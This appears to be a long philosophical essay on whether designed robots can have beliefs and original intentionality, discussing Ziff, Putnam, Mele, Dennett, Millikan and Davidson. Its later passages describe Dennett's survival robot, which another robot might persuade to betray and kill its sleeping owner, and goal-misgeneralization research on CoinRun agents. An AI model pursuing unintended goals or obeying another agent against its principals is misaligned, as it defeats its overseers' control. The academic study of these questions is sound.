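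A defender of Ziff can correctly reply that Adam and Eve were living creatures, so they are no exception to his rule about language. But this reply undermines his argument about programming. If God could plan Eve in detail and she could still feel ashamed, then a maker's plan does not rule out feelings, and whether a robot could have them would depend entirely on whether it is alive.

The view that a machine only carries out other people's ideas is much older than Ziff's argument. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark described the machines she knew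 about and did not rule out a machine that could learn.

Turing also considered two other versions of the objection. The first is that machines never do anything really new. He asked in reply how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown from what his teachers taught him. The second is that machines never surprise us. He replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations hastily. He thought the objection relied on the mistaken assumption, to which philosophers are particularly prone, that someone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. The designer of the chess program knew every rule in it but had not seen that the rules would bring the queen out early.

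Turing said that machines often surprised him. This counts against the idea that designers intend everything their machines do, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine has thoughts, because the weather and dice surprise people too.

### Putnam's robot Oscar

In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) asked whether a robot called Oscar could be conscious, by which he meant having thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings. Oscar is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the simplest and most revealing account of his behaviour uses the same psychological states, related to each other in the same ways, as the best account of ours. Two people with the same psychology may act differently, so Oscar need not act exactly as any particular person does.

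Putnam first examined arguments against Oscar. According to the phonograph-record argument, a robot plays back behaviour as a record plays music, so if we laugh at Oscar's joke, we are enjoying his programmer's wit. Putnam accepted this for a robot whose brain is a library of routines that the programmer imagined in full detail. But such a robot could never learn anything its programmer didn't know, so it would not have a human psychology.

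He then described a robot whose programmer built in only certain psychological laws. It starts out as helpless as a baby and grows up among people. Knowing those laws wouldn't let the programmer predict what it will do, just as a psychologist who knew every law of human psychology might be little better than anyone else at predicting what her friends will do. When the robot one day makes up a joke, the programmer has invented the system that produced it but not the joke itself.

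Most robots in this report neither resemble a phonograph playing a record nor learn. Robot A learned nothing, but its makers hadn't imagined each of its rescues, because its route depended on where H was. The phonograph comparison therefore describes it badly, and Putnam's answer about learning doesn't apply to it either. A warehouse robot with one fixed reflex is much more like the record.

According to the reprogramming argument, a robot has no real character because somebody could reprogram it at any time to do the opposite. On this view, if surgeons imposed a new and completely fixed set of responses on a person, that person would be a monster and no longer fully human. Putnam replied that this assumes programmed behaviour must be predictable and lack all spontaneity. If brain surgery turns a criminal into a good citizen but leaves him able to learn and change, and perhaps to become a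 criminal again, the surgeons haven't created a monster. And if the robot Oscar has a human psychology, his engineers can reprogram him only as far as surgeons could reprogram one of us.

Vanderelst and Winfield turned a helpful robot into a harmful one by putting a minus sign in one line of code. The edit was so easy because a single number determined everything the robot pursued, which shows how simple the blue robot's goals were. It doesn't support the reprogramming argument, because the goals would be just as easy to reverse if the robot had assembled itself by accident, with no designer. Putnam made a related point in answer to Kurt Baier, who had argued that engineers could always rewire a robot so that the state that had made it act pleased made it act hurt. Putnam thought this might be possible if the state was peripheral, but not if it was a highly structured state of the whole brain.

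Baier also objected that he says something looks red because he knows he is having a certain sensation, whereas a robot says so because an internal state causes it to. Putnam imagined a community of robots who know no more about their own wiring than the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system. Their scientists discover that a robot is in the state "flip-flop 72 is on" whenever something looks red to it. A robot philosopher could then insist, as Baier does, that the flip-flop doesn't fully explain what he says, because he also understands his words and wishes to tell the others what he sees. Putnam thought that Baier and the robot philosopher were both right. Describing someone's psychology is different from describing his circuits or brain cells, and a complete account of the circuits doesn't make the psychological description false.

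### Could we be artefacts too?

Putnam's main objection to these arguments is that they rely only on the facts that robots are artefacts and that they are deterministic physical systems whose designers selected their behaviour in advance. It is only contingently true that human beings are different. We might discover that superintelligent creators had made us and had anticipated every word we would say. If the arguments were sound, we would then have to conclude that we had never been conscious. The arguments also do not apply to all robots, since some imaginable robots would learn and do things that nobody had planned.

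A defender of the designer view could accept that we too would have no beliefs if we had been designed. A woman who learned that she had been designed would then have to concede that she had never believed there was milk in the fridge, although she had gone there for it every morning and been annoyed when it ran out. It is hard to see how she could accept this without believing it.

Putnam also answered a version of the argument about life. Ziff had argued to him in conversation that if a garden flower turned out to be made of gears and vacuum tubes, we would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Putnam agreed, but noted that plants show little behaviour, so we naturally judge them by their structure. When something looks and acts like an animal, the organisation of its behaviour matters more. He imagined two androids with the same psychology and the same degree of programming,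 one made of something soft like protoplasm and the other of hardware. Ziff might have to say that only the first was conscious, and Putnam doubted that the meaning of "alive" requires this distinction.

He added that people can imagine a robot that hates humans or falls in love, but not a married bachelor. This is suggestive at best, because people also seem able to imagine travelling back in time and preventing their own births.

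None of this showed that Oscar is conscious, and Putnam found the arguments for it no better than those against. He concluded that we have to decide the question, by choosing whether to accept robots as members of our linguistic community, and cannot discover the answer. He favoured accepting them, and compared discriminating against robots for their hard bodies with discriminating against people for their skin colour. Rogers Albritton, commenting on the paper, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote".

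That vote doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, because nobody thinks it has a human psychology. But Putnam's objection to the designer view doesn't depend on how human the robot is. If we would still have beliefs even if someone had designed us, then having a designer can't be what stops the robot from having them.

### A life that somebody planned

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a more detailed case of a designed person. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, in a woman named Mary. Diana has worked out that the egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who will deliberate carefully, judge that a particular act is best, and bring about the event by performing it.

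Mele uses the case to discuss free will. Some philosophers think that Ernie isn't free or morally responsible, and that he doesn't differ in any relevant way from somebody conceived normally in the same universe. They conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe is free. Others reply that Ernie is as free as anyone else, however strange his origins. But both sides can agree that Ernie makes a judgment and acts on it. Diana's plan depends on this, because she chose that arrangement of atoms to produce a man who would make that judgment when the time came.

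So "he did it because Diana arranged it" and "he did it because he thought it best" are both true, and neither makes the other unnecessary. Diana's intention explains why a man with these beliefs exists, and those beliefs explain what he does. Someone who defends the designer view by saying that the engineers' intentions fully explain the robot's dodge has to show that the robot's own states don't play a similar role. If the engineers got the robot to dodge by giving it states that track crates, those states can still help explain the dodge.

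Ernie has beliefs by stipulation, so his story can't show that a robot has any. It shows only that a complete explanation of behaviour in terms of a designer leaves open whether the agent has beliefs.

Comparing cases in which a maker or operator is involved to different degrees helps show how much of a robot's behavior the designer explains.

| Case | What responds to the danger at the time | What would happen if the maker or operator fell asleep |
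|---|---|---|
| A remote-controlled robot dodges a crate | The operator, who watches through a camera | The crate would hit it |
| A robot rolls left at noon because of a timer, just as a crate falls | Nothing | It would still roll left, whether or not a crate fell |
| Robot A rescues H | A's simulation | A would still rescue H |
| Ernie does what Diana planned | Ernie's judgment | He would still do it |

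The performance claim, that the designers do the dodging by means of the robot, fits the remote-controlled robot well. The operator believes that a crate is falling, and we don't need to credit the robot with that belief too. The claim fits robot A less well. No engineer in Bristol tracked H from one half-second to the next and decided where A should go. The team wanted A to rescue whoever was in danger, but that general wish was not enough to steer A around the arena. Something in the robot and its laptop had to register where H was heading, though whether we should call that state a belief is a further question.

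### Whose needs and interests?

Long doesn't think a robot's unpredictability shows that it has a mind. He discusses Harry, an android that William Lycan invented to argue the opposite case. Harry passes for a talented American adult. Lycan says chance defects, bugs and randomising devices will give Harry quirks, so that people who knew only his original program could hardly predict him at all. Long replies that computers become unreliable with age, but this doesn't give them minds. He imagines a robot servant that starts to speak rudely and refuses to tend bar at parties. Its owner might suspect resentment, but a fault in its circuits or a secret change to its program could explain the rudeness just as well.

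According to Long, Harry has no interests or needs of his own. A probe on Mars looks for the features of the planet that interest its makers, not the probe. Engineers could make Harry recharge himself and become aggressive when somebody stopped him, but his smooth running would be their concern, not his. Lycan thinks the origin of a purpose is irrelevant to whether something has it. For Long, the origin matters because it shows whose purpose it is. Long had already argued in *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (1994) that inanimate mechanisms are incapable of genuinely purposive behaviour.

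Another of Lycan's characters, Hubert, is a human being whom scientists assemble from synthetic cells. But Long concedes that Hubert could have a mind, even if his makers designed him carefully by genetic manipulation, as long as he grows and functions as a living organism does. Long says explicitly that artificiality is not what counts against robots. So he can't rely on the fact that Harry's purposes came from engineers, since some of Hubert's might have come from his makers too. Long has to say that being alive makes the difference, as Ziff did in his argument about language.

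Long's point about needs is more persuasive for some beliefs than for others. It is persuasive when the worker says that the robot believes harm should be avoided. If nothing matters to the robot, it is unclear what harm could mean to it, and it seems to be the engineers who think harm should be avoided, since they would have to pay for repairs. It is much less clear why a robot would need interests of its own to believe that a crate is about to land, since a person who has lost all interest in life can still notice that it is raining.

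Deborah Johnson gives the designer view its best-known modern form in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She argues that technology is not neutral, because designers build their intentions into a computer system when they make it respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Users then use it for their own purposes. Designers, users and the artefact all contribute to what the system does, and we misunderstand what happened if we leave any of them out. But she denies that the artefact is a moral agent, because moral agents act from their own mental states, including an intention to act that arises from their freedom, and computers have no mental states.

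Johnson's account fits the warehouse robot. The designers made it ready to dodge, the company bought it to protect its stock, and both would have to answer for it if it rolled over someone's foot. As an account of responsibility, this is hard to improve on, but it leaves open whether the robot has beliefs. A philosopher who credits the robot with beliefs would dispute Johnson's premise that computers lack mental states. Being ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways is also a disposition, so someone who thinks beliefs are patterns of dispositions could agree with Johnson about who installed the pattern and why, and still ask whether it is rich enough to count as a belief.

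In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features that an observer takes into account. At a given level, an agent must be interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes its state).

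One of their examples is MENACE, a set of matchboxes full of coloured beads that Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses. Somebody draws a bead to choose each move, and adds or removes beads after the game depending on the result. To an observer who sees only the moves, MENACE adapts to its opponents, but one who also sees the beads and knows the procedure sees it following a fixed rule. Similarly, a customer watching the warehouse robot might see it as an agent, while its programmer sees it following a rule.

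Floridi and Sanders concluded that artificial agents can be sources of moral good and evil. They also concluded that we can hold these agents accountable, in the sense that we can correct or remove them, without holding them responsible as we do people. This conflicts with Johnson's claim that only something with mental states can be a moral agent. But it doesn't help the worker, because Floridi and Sanders called their subject a "mind-less morality" and deliberately set aside the question of whether artificial agents have mental states. A machine could therefore satisfy all three of their conditions without believing anything.

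### Robots as puppets and statues

In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023), Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer try to explain why people greet social robots, answer their questions and apologise to them while knowing that the robots are machines. They argue that people treat such a robot as a depiction of somebody, much as they treat a puppet or an actor on a stage. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* sees both a block of marble and David. Children talk to Kermit the Frog, and most adults in the room can join in without forgetting that a puppeteer is operating him.

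On this view, "the robot believes that the visitor is lost" may be true in the way that "Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer" is true. It describes the character, not the machine. The robot's designers or operators are responsible for what the character says. The theory explains how somebody can chat happily with a robot receptionist and then switch it off without guilt. It also explains why people differ in how readily they play along, as theatre audiences do.

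Clark and Fischer's theory doesn't apply to every robot. A machine that carries pallets has no face or name and probably doesn't depict anybody. More importantly, a depicted belief can't move anything. Hamlet's suspicion is depicted, but the actor lifts the sword, and he has his own beliefs about where the other actor is standing. Long compares Harry to a puppet with "electronically controlled strings", but nobody pulls the strings while the puppet moves, so whatever registers the other actor's position must be in the puppet. When a social robot steps round a chair, the character may believe that a chair is in the way, but something in the machine also has to detect the chair. Clark and Fischer explain how people can talk about the character's beliefs without committing themselves to the machine having any, but they don't show that it has none.

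### What people say about robots

Ziff's argument about language includes a claim about how people talk, which can be checked. His example was feeling tired, and people do seem reluctant to ascribe feelings to robots. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare pairs of characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The answers varied along two main dimensions, which the researchers called experience (such as hunger and pain) and agency (such as planning and thought). Kismet scored almost nothing for experience but had a middling score for agency.

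People also explain robot behaviour in much the same terms as human behaviour. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Sam Thellman, Annika Silvervarg and Tom Ziemke showed 90 participants pictures and descriptions of eight behaviours, performed by a person for some participants and by a humanoid robot for others. Participants rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation. The ratings for the robot and the person were very similar, although they differed systematically in how plausible participants found explanations that mentioned goals and dispositions.

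People who choose among ready-made explanations may accept ones that mention goals, even if they would never have mentioned goals themselves. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle avoided this problem in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) by asking people to explain behaviours in their own words and then classifying the answers. People used the same basic kinds of explanation for robots as for humans, including reasons that imply beliefs and desires, but in somewhat different proportions.

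If ordinary speakers heard "the robot thinks the door is open" as a contradiction, they would be unlikely to offer such explanations so freely. This is some evidence against extending Ziff's rule from feelings to beliefs. But Ziff was talking about literal speech, and we can't tell from these answers whether people were speaking literally or loosely, as the makers of the electric blanket perhaps were.

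Edoardo Datteri addresses this problem in *Folk-Ontological Stances Toward Robots and Psychological Human Likeness* (2025). Researchers often say that people can attribute mental states to robots without committing to whether those states are real. Datteri argues that it isn't clear how this is possible on a plausible understanding of what "attributing" a state involves. He distinguishes several attitudes a person might have. A realist thinks that the robot's belief exists, a fictionalist treats it as part of a story, an agnostic has no view, and a reductionist thinks that the belief is real but is nothing more than a physical state of the robot. All of them might give the same answer on a questionnaire, so Datteri recommends asking people directly what they think about the reality of robots' minds.

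The way a robot talks about itself could also affect the answers. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, describe a system for studying this. Their simulated robot is a small wheeled base that drives around a flat or a bookshop. A language model generates the robot's commentary on its actions in one of three styles, while the behaviour stays the same. When asked to go to the wellness shelves, the robot may say in one style that it believes it knows where it is going. In another it describes the goal and function of the movement, and in the third it reports low-level operations. Researchers can show people the video alone or with one of the three commentaries, and compare the mental states people ascribe to the robot.

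If people ascribe more beliefs to the robot that says "I believe", the difference can't be due to its actions in the bookshop, which were the same every time. The experimenters chose the word, so the designer view would be right about the robot's speech, whether or not it is right about the robot's movements.

The same system keeps a list of what its designers call beliefs. Each entry has a content, a level of confidence and a source, so the robot can report that it is 95 per cent confident of its position, based on its wheel measurements. Each "desire" is labelled according to whether it came from a user's command or from inside the system. Pisaneschi and colleagues say that they use these terms to organise information, not to claim that the robot has mental states. A representationalist asking whether the robot believes anything would ignore how it describes itself and examine how it uses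 the list. The robot could keep and use the list in the same way while describing itself only in terms of motors and coordinates.

Surveys can therefore show whether a sentence sounds odd and what people expect from a robot, and better questions could show how literally people mean what they say, but surveys can't establish whether the sentence is true. For centuries, people sincerely and literally called whales fish, and surveying them would not have revealed the mistake.

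## The survival robot: whose meaning do its inner states carry?

Suppose the warehouse robot has an inner state that switches on when something falls towards it, and that this state makes its wheels turn. An engineer labels the state "danger here" on a diagram. According to the meaning claim, one part of the designer view, the state is about danger only because the engineers gave it that job. Dennett argued that if this is a reason to deny that the meaning is the robot's own, there is a very similar reason to deny that our inner states have meaning of their own.

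### Original and derived intentionality

Some things seem to get their intentionality, or aboutness, from people. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba", which are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use such marks to communicate. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality, which Searle calls intrinsic, if it doesn't get its aboutness from something else. Many philosophers think our thoughts have original intentionality.

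According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that the meaning of words depends on the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind and brain. If so, the engineer's label means something only because of people's minds, and Searle would say the same about the state it labels.

The usual examples make this view attractive, though Dennett and Haugeland remark that this line of thought is persuasive but isn't really an argument. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for people to read. If somebody put the text into a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might feel she was talking to someone, but she would still be using a reference book. A chess computer has states that stand for positions on the board and has the goal of winning, but it seems natural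 to say it is only our toy.

Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes something closer to an argument. Computers handle symbols according to their shapes, and shapes don't favour any particular interpretation. He imagines a machine that prints lines such as "=5=1÷". With the ordinary meanings of the symbols, this is gibberish. Under one alternative key it reads "9 ÷ 9 = 8", which is false, and under another "1 + 1 = 2". There are over a trillion ways to distribute the fifteen ordinary meanings among the machine's fifteen symbols. If we have to choose one, it seems any meaning in the machine must come from us, as with smoke signals.

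But the same example shows that the choice isn't arbitrary. The last key turns every line the machine prints into a true equation. Someone with this key can predict that a line beginning "7401" will end with "×", because nine minus six is three. Haugeland concludes that such a key reflects a real connection between the symbols and numbers. A robot's sensors and wheels limit our choice even more. If a state comes on whenever a rabbit runs past, reading it as a report of a flaming giraffe would be perverse.

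### A coin slot in Panama

Dennett illustrates derived intentionality with the coin slot on an American drinks machine. A quarter puts the device into a state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. The same physical laws govern both responses, and accepting a disc is a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine wanted it to accept quarters.

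Now suppose that the device ends up in Panama. Standard vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the Panamanian quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984, which American mints struck from the same metal stock. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses the device because it will accept quarter-balboas, then Q means "quarter-balboa" and accepting a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the device has changed. If the device reached Panama by accident, Dennett thinks its first acceptance of a coin there means nothing, though people may soon notice how useful it is and start using it to detect quarter-balboas.

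When Dennett raised this example with Fodor, Fodor replied that it was irrelevant because Searle was right about artefacts like that. Fodor and Searle both thought that a coin slot's states, unlike a person's thoughts, have only derived intentionality. Dennett therefore looked for an artefact that would be harder to dismiss.

### Asleep until 2401

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett asks you to suppose that you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and that the only way to get there is to lie unconscious in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't assume that your remote descendants will take an interest in you. You could install it somewhere with plenty of water and sunlight, but it would be stuck there if somebody decided to build a motorway through the site. So you build a giant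 mobile robot and put the capsule inside it. He compares the fixed installation to a plant and the robot to an animal.

You will be asleep, so you can't steer the robot. It has to find energy, notice dangers, move to safer ground and make its own plans as circumstances change. To economise, you make its powers of discrimination no finer than it will probably need. Other people may have had the same idea, so the robot may have to compete with theirs for fuel and lubricants, and work out when an alliance would help. To do all this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its own states and report on them. Dennett thinks the robot's own account of what its states mean, which the coin slot can't give, would probably be the best evidence we could easily get.

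The robot's ultimate goal is to preserve you, but it will set itself other goals along the way. Some of these may lead to century-long projects, and some of the projects may be unwise. It may even act against your purposes. Another robot might persuade it to put some other cause ahead of its mission, and it might destroy itself, with you on board, for that cause.

If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot doesn't really plan, decide or see anything. It just behaves as if it did, and its states are about fuel and danger only because of its role as your protector.

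### From the robot to us

Dennett thinks that anyone who says this about the robot has to say it about people too. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The survival robot's states have only derived intentionality, because you designed the robot to serve your ends.
2. If design by something else makes the robot's intentionality derived, it does the same for anything else that came about in this way.
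3. Natural selection designed us, in effect, to preserve our genes.
4. Our intentionality is therefore derived too.

The claim about genes comes from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which describes living bodies as survival machines. Genes can't look for food or run away, but they last longer inside bodies that can. Our interests may differ from our genes' interests, as when people use contraception, just as the robot's may come to differ from yours. Putnam only imagined discovering that we were artefacts, but Dennett thinks we have more or less discovered it, except that we had no maker.

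He thinks our thoughts really are about things, but that their intentionality is derived in the same way as a robot's. If you memorise a shopping list instead of writing it down, whatever stores the list in your brain has the same status as the ink would have had.

The comparison with the shopping list obscures the difference between two ways of borrowing meaning. *Symbols, Computation* (2012) treats "derived intentionality" as ambiguous, and discusses causally derived intentionality separately. For example, a pupil may believe that whales are mammals because her teacher told her so, but her belief is still about whales even if the teacher never thinks about her again. A knot in a handkerchief, by contrast, stands for a dental appointment only as long as somebody takes it that way.

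Ink on paper is like the knot, because it does nothing until somebody reads it. But nobody reads the survival robot's states while you are asleep. If one of them registers fuel to the north, the robot itself uses it to go north. Haugeland makes a similar point about books. A book pays no attention to what is printed in it, which is one reason we credit its statements to the author. A perfect robot would seem to act on its opinions, defend them, and change them when the evidence went against them, and he thinks that this would suggest that the opinions were its own. (He expects less from this dispute than from the question of whether computers will ever behave with the full range of human common sense.)

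So the first step of the argument is true if it means that the robot's states come from your plans. It is much less plausible if it means that they are about fuel only because somebody takes them to be, and the conclusion that the robot isn't really planning depends on this second reading.

### Can natural selection lend us anything?

Natural selection doesn't want anything, whereas you wanted the robot to protect you. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, and he asks how real thoughts could get their meaning from a process that has purposes only in a metaphorical sense. He answers that thoughts can't always get their meaning from an earlier designer's thoughts, because that would require an endless series of designers. He prefers to end the series with a process that had no thoughts but still favoured some designs for particular reasons. Hearts, for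 example, spread because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make.

A believer in original intentionality can use this against Dennett. If the robot's states are about things only because of your intentions, and natural selection has no intentions, then our intentionality doesn't come from anyone else's. The robot's intentionality would be derived and ours original, as Searle said. I think this is a good reply to Dennett's conclusion as he words it. But Searle's side then has a difficulty, because natural selection has no thoughts and still produced creatures whose thoughts are really about things, and it isn't clear why an engineer who has thoughts couldn't do the same.

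Dennett needs selection to explain our intentionality in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer's. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) doubts that it does, though he thinks that selection's lack of a plan is not a problem for Dennett.

Part of this doubt comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that selection only eliminates individuals and doesn't explain why the survivors have their traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring. A chance mutation gives the daughter a useful trait, while the son lacks it and dies young. The daughter then has a child with the same trait. The child inherited it from her mother, who got it from the mutation, and her uncle's death made no difference. Other philosophers reply that selection over many generations does help explain why animals have their traits. Nanay also criticizes Sober's argument,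 so he uses it only to show that Dennett relies on a controversial assumption.

Nanay's other objection is about what makes two things the same type. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to do that. Your heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping, but this follows only if your heart is the same type of thing as theirs. Sharing a function can't make them the same type, since the function is what we are trying to explain. Sharing a shape can't either, because a malformed heart is still a heart. If having copies of the same genes were enough, an eagle's wing would be the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. He concludes that design explains a computer's function in a way that selection doesn't explain ours, so the computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours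 isn't.

This is a problem for anyone who says that hearts are for pumping because of natural selection, and many biologists will be more confident of that claim than of any theory about types. It also doesn't help the designer view much. As Nanay says, his argument shows only that we can't establish that computers think just by comparing programmers with evolution, not that computers can't think.

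### What Jones means by "horse"

Dennett also uses the coin slot to defend his view that there may be no fact about which of two equally good interpretations is right. Only the device's purpose can settle what Q means, and he thinks the same is true of our thoughts.

In Dennett's example, a man named Jones looks out of his window and thinks he sees a horse. Somebody then moves him to a planet where horses are replaced by "schmorses", which look just like horses but belong to a different species. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly believe it is a horse, or rightly believe it is a schmorse? Searle and Fodor think there is a fact about which he believes, whatever an interpreter would say. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about what the coin slot's state means on its first day in Panama.

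In his letter to Dennett about this essay, McCarthy mentions a less fanciful case. His thirteen-month-old son said "wah-wah" when he saw a dog, a cat or a picture of an animal, or when he heard barking. If the boy says it to a cat, it is hard to say whether he has made a mistake, and there may be no answer until he learns to tell dogs from cats. This makes Dennett's view plausible for a child's first words, but most of us feel much surer that an adult means something definite by "horse".

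Fodor tried to explain what gives a thought that definite meaning. In *Psychosemantics*, he considers someone who mistakes a cow for a horse. Cows can make him think "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would make him think it even if cows never did. Fodor concludes that the thought is about horses. Dennett objects that, on this account, it could still be about horses and anything else that looks like one.

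Even if Fodor is right, nothing in his explanation seems to exclude robots. Perhaps an empty cardboard box triggers the robot's "danger here" state only because heavy crates do, while crates would trigger it even if boxes didn't. If this kind of dependence determines what Jones means, it seems able to determine what the robot's state means too, without help from the engineers. Fodor therefore needs a reason beyond this theory to agree with Searle about artefacts.

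Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with Dennett that evolution shaped our minds, but thinks his account makes too much depend on interpretation. A clothes dryer's wiring diagram describes how the makers meant the dryer to work, and is most useful when it doesn't work that way. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that theories of function that leave out history can't deal properly with things that can't do their job. In her view, what a state represents depends on its function, and its function depends on what selection or learning favoured in the past. That is a matter of historical fact, even if the evidence has disappeared.

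Millikan accepts that some contents are vague. When a frog catches a fly, a signal from its eye guides its tongue. There may be no principled way to decide whether that signal is about a fly or about food, though it isn't about a dark spot on the retina, because such spots never fed frogs. Dennett, following W. V. O. Quine and Davidson, thinks that we can only interpret a person's beliefs together, so uncertainty about one affects the others. Millikan replies that vagueness about flies and food doesn't spread to other contents like this, and that most of our thoughts have fairly definite contents.

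If Millikan is right, a state isn't defective because it got its content from a history of design. The engineers presumably tested several circuits and kept one that responded to objects heavy enough to do damage. In that case, "danger here" really means danger, and the robot makes a real mistake when it flees from an empty box. The content can also extend to cases that nobody considered. Millikan says that her digestive system was designed to digest chocolate mousse, among other things, though selection never favoured that in particular. In the same way, the circuit's job includes responding to falling pianos.

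### Swampman

If history gives states their content, then a creature without a history shouldn't have any thoughts. Davidson described such a creature in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning destroys his body as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks out of the swamp and seems to greet his friends in English. Davidson said that it doesn't recognise them, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean anything by its words. He was thinking of an individual's own past, but theories based on natural selection also imply that the copy has no thoughts.

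Suppose a branch falls towards Swampman and he steps aside. He does this because of the same brain processes that would have made Davidson step aside. Many people find it hard to believe that Davidson would have seen the danger but Swampman doesn't.

Millikan doesn't take the Swampman case very seriously. She compares it to finding ink marks on paper that match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would expect the rest of the paper to match the rest of the city only if you thought somebody had drawn a map. Likewise, we expect a creature that has behaved sensibly so far to go on doing so because we assume something designed it to. Dennett compares philosophers who ask about Swampman to someone who asks physicists whether an object that attracts iron without the inner alignment of a magnet would be a magnet. He thinks physicists who found such an object would have more important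 questions than what to call it.

These replies give good reasons not to expect to meet Swampman. But Davidson stipulates that he is an exact copy, so he will go on behaving sensibly, however unlikely that is. A theory of what meaning consists in should therefore address his case.

Either answer about Swampman is a problem for anyone who argues that the robot can't have thoughts because it was designed. If Swampman's states mean nothing because he has no history, then a history is what gives states their meaning, and the robot has one. Its states may get their meaning from the engineers, but that is a reason to think they mean something. If Swampman does see the danger, then a creature can have thoughts whatever its history, so the robot's history can't prevent it from having them. A critic could still say that the robot is built in the wrong way to have thoughts. This seems to be Searle's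 real objection, since he allows in *Minds, brains, and programs* that an artefact could think if it duplicated the causal powers of a brain.

### Acting on a borrowed meaning

Even if the robot's "danger here" state means danger only because the engineers gave it that job, the robot could still act on it, because what gave a state its job is a separate question from what uses it.

| Case | What gave the state its job | What uses the state now |
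|---|---|---|
| Blue ink on a map | The mapmaker | Whoever reads the map |
| The coin slot's state Q | The machine's owners | The drinks machine |
| "Fuel to the north" in the survival robot | You, before you fell asleep | The robot |
| A person's belief that a branch is falling | Natural selection and learning | The person |
| The matching state in Swampman | Nothing | Swampman |

An opponent could reply that the state's meaning has nothing to do with the robot's movement. Another company might buy the same model for a depot where light parcels drop from a chute. The parcels couldn't hurt the robot, but the company would want it out of the way so that the parcels land on a conveyor belt. By Dennett's reasoning about Panama, the state would then mean something like "make room". The robot would roll two metres to the left in both buildings, so the circuit seems to move it whatever the state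 means.

But the same is true of Jones. If he likes to photograph horses, he will reach for his camera on either planet, whether his thought is about a horse or a schmorse. If this shows that the robot doesn't act on what its state means, it also shows that Jones doesn't act on what his thought means.

The meaning also helps to explain something that the circuit alone doesn't, namely why a state of this kind controls the wheels at all. In the warehouse, the engineers connected it to the wheels because it came on when there was danger. Fred Dretske called this the structuring cause of a behaviour, as opposed to the crate that triggers it. Here the designer view has a strong point, since the explanation goes through what the engineers knew and wanted. (Dretske thought that a machine that learned could acquire meanings that nobody had assigned to it.)

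The warehouse robot acts on its "danger here" state in a limited sense. The state guides its wheels, and without it the robot would stay where it was and the crate would hit it. But unlike Haugeland's perfect robot, it can't defend the claim that there is danger, and nothing in the state means that anyone should avoid harm.

The survival robot can do much more with its states, and your intentions explain less and less of what it does with them. Suppose that another robot has persuaded it to join a cause that will lead to your death, and it drives north to refuel for the journey. One of its states may mean "fuel to the north" because of you, but your wish to reach the year 2401 doesn't explain why the robot is driving north.

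## A trained agent that pursues what its designers did not intend

Dennett's survival robot turns against its owner in a thought experiment, but researchers have trained real agents that pursue something their designers didn't intend. The best-known of these agents plays a simple video game. We can use it to test the designer view, read as the causal claim that a falling crate merely triggers a robot's movement and the designers' intentions explain it.

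### The coin at the end of the level

The game is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Only the coin earns a reward.

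In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play this game. Each agent was a neural network that took in the picture on the screen and put out a move, such as running right or jumping. At first the moves were more or less random. When a series of moves happened to end at the coin, which was worth ten points, the training program adjusted the network to make such moves more likely in similar situations. Nobody wrote a rule for jumping over a saw or running to the right. Training ran for 200 million steps across 100,000 different levels, which took about thirty hours on one graphics processor.

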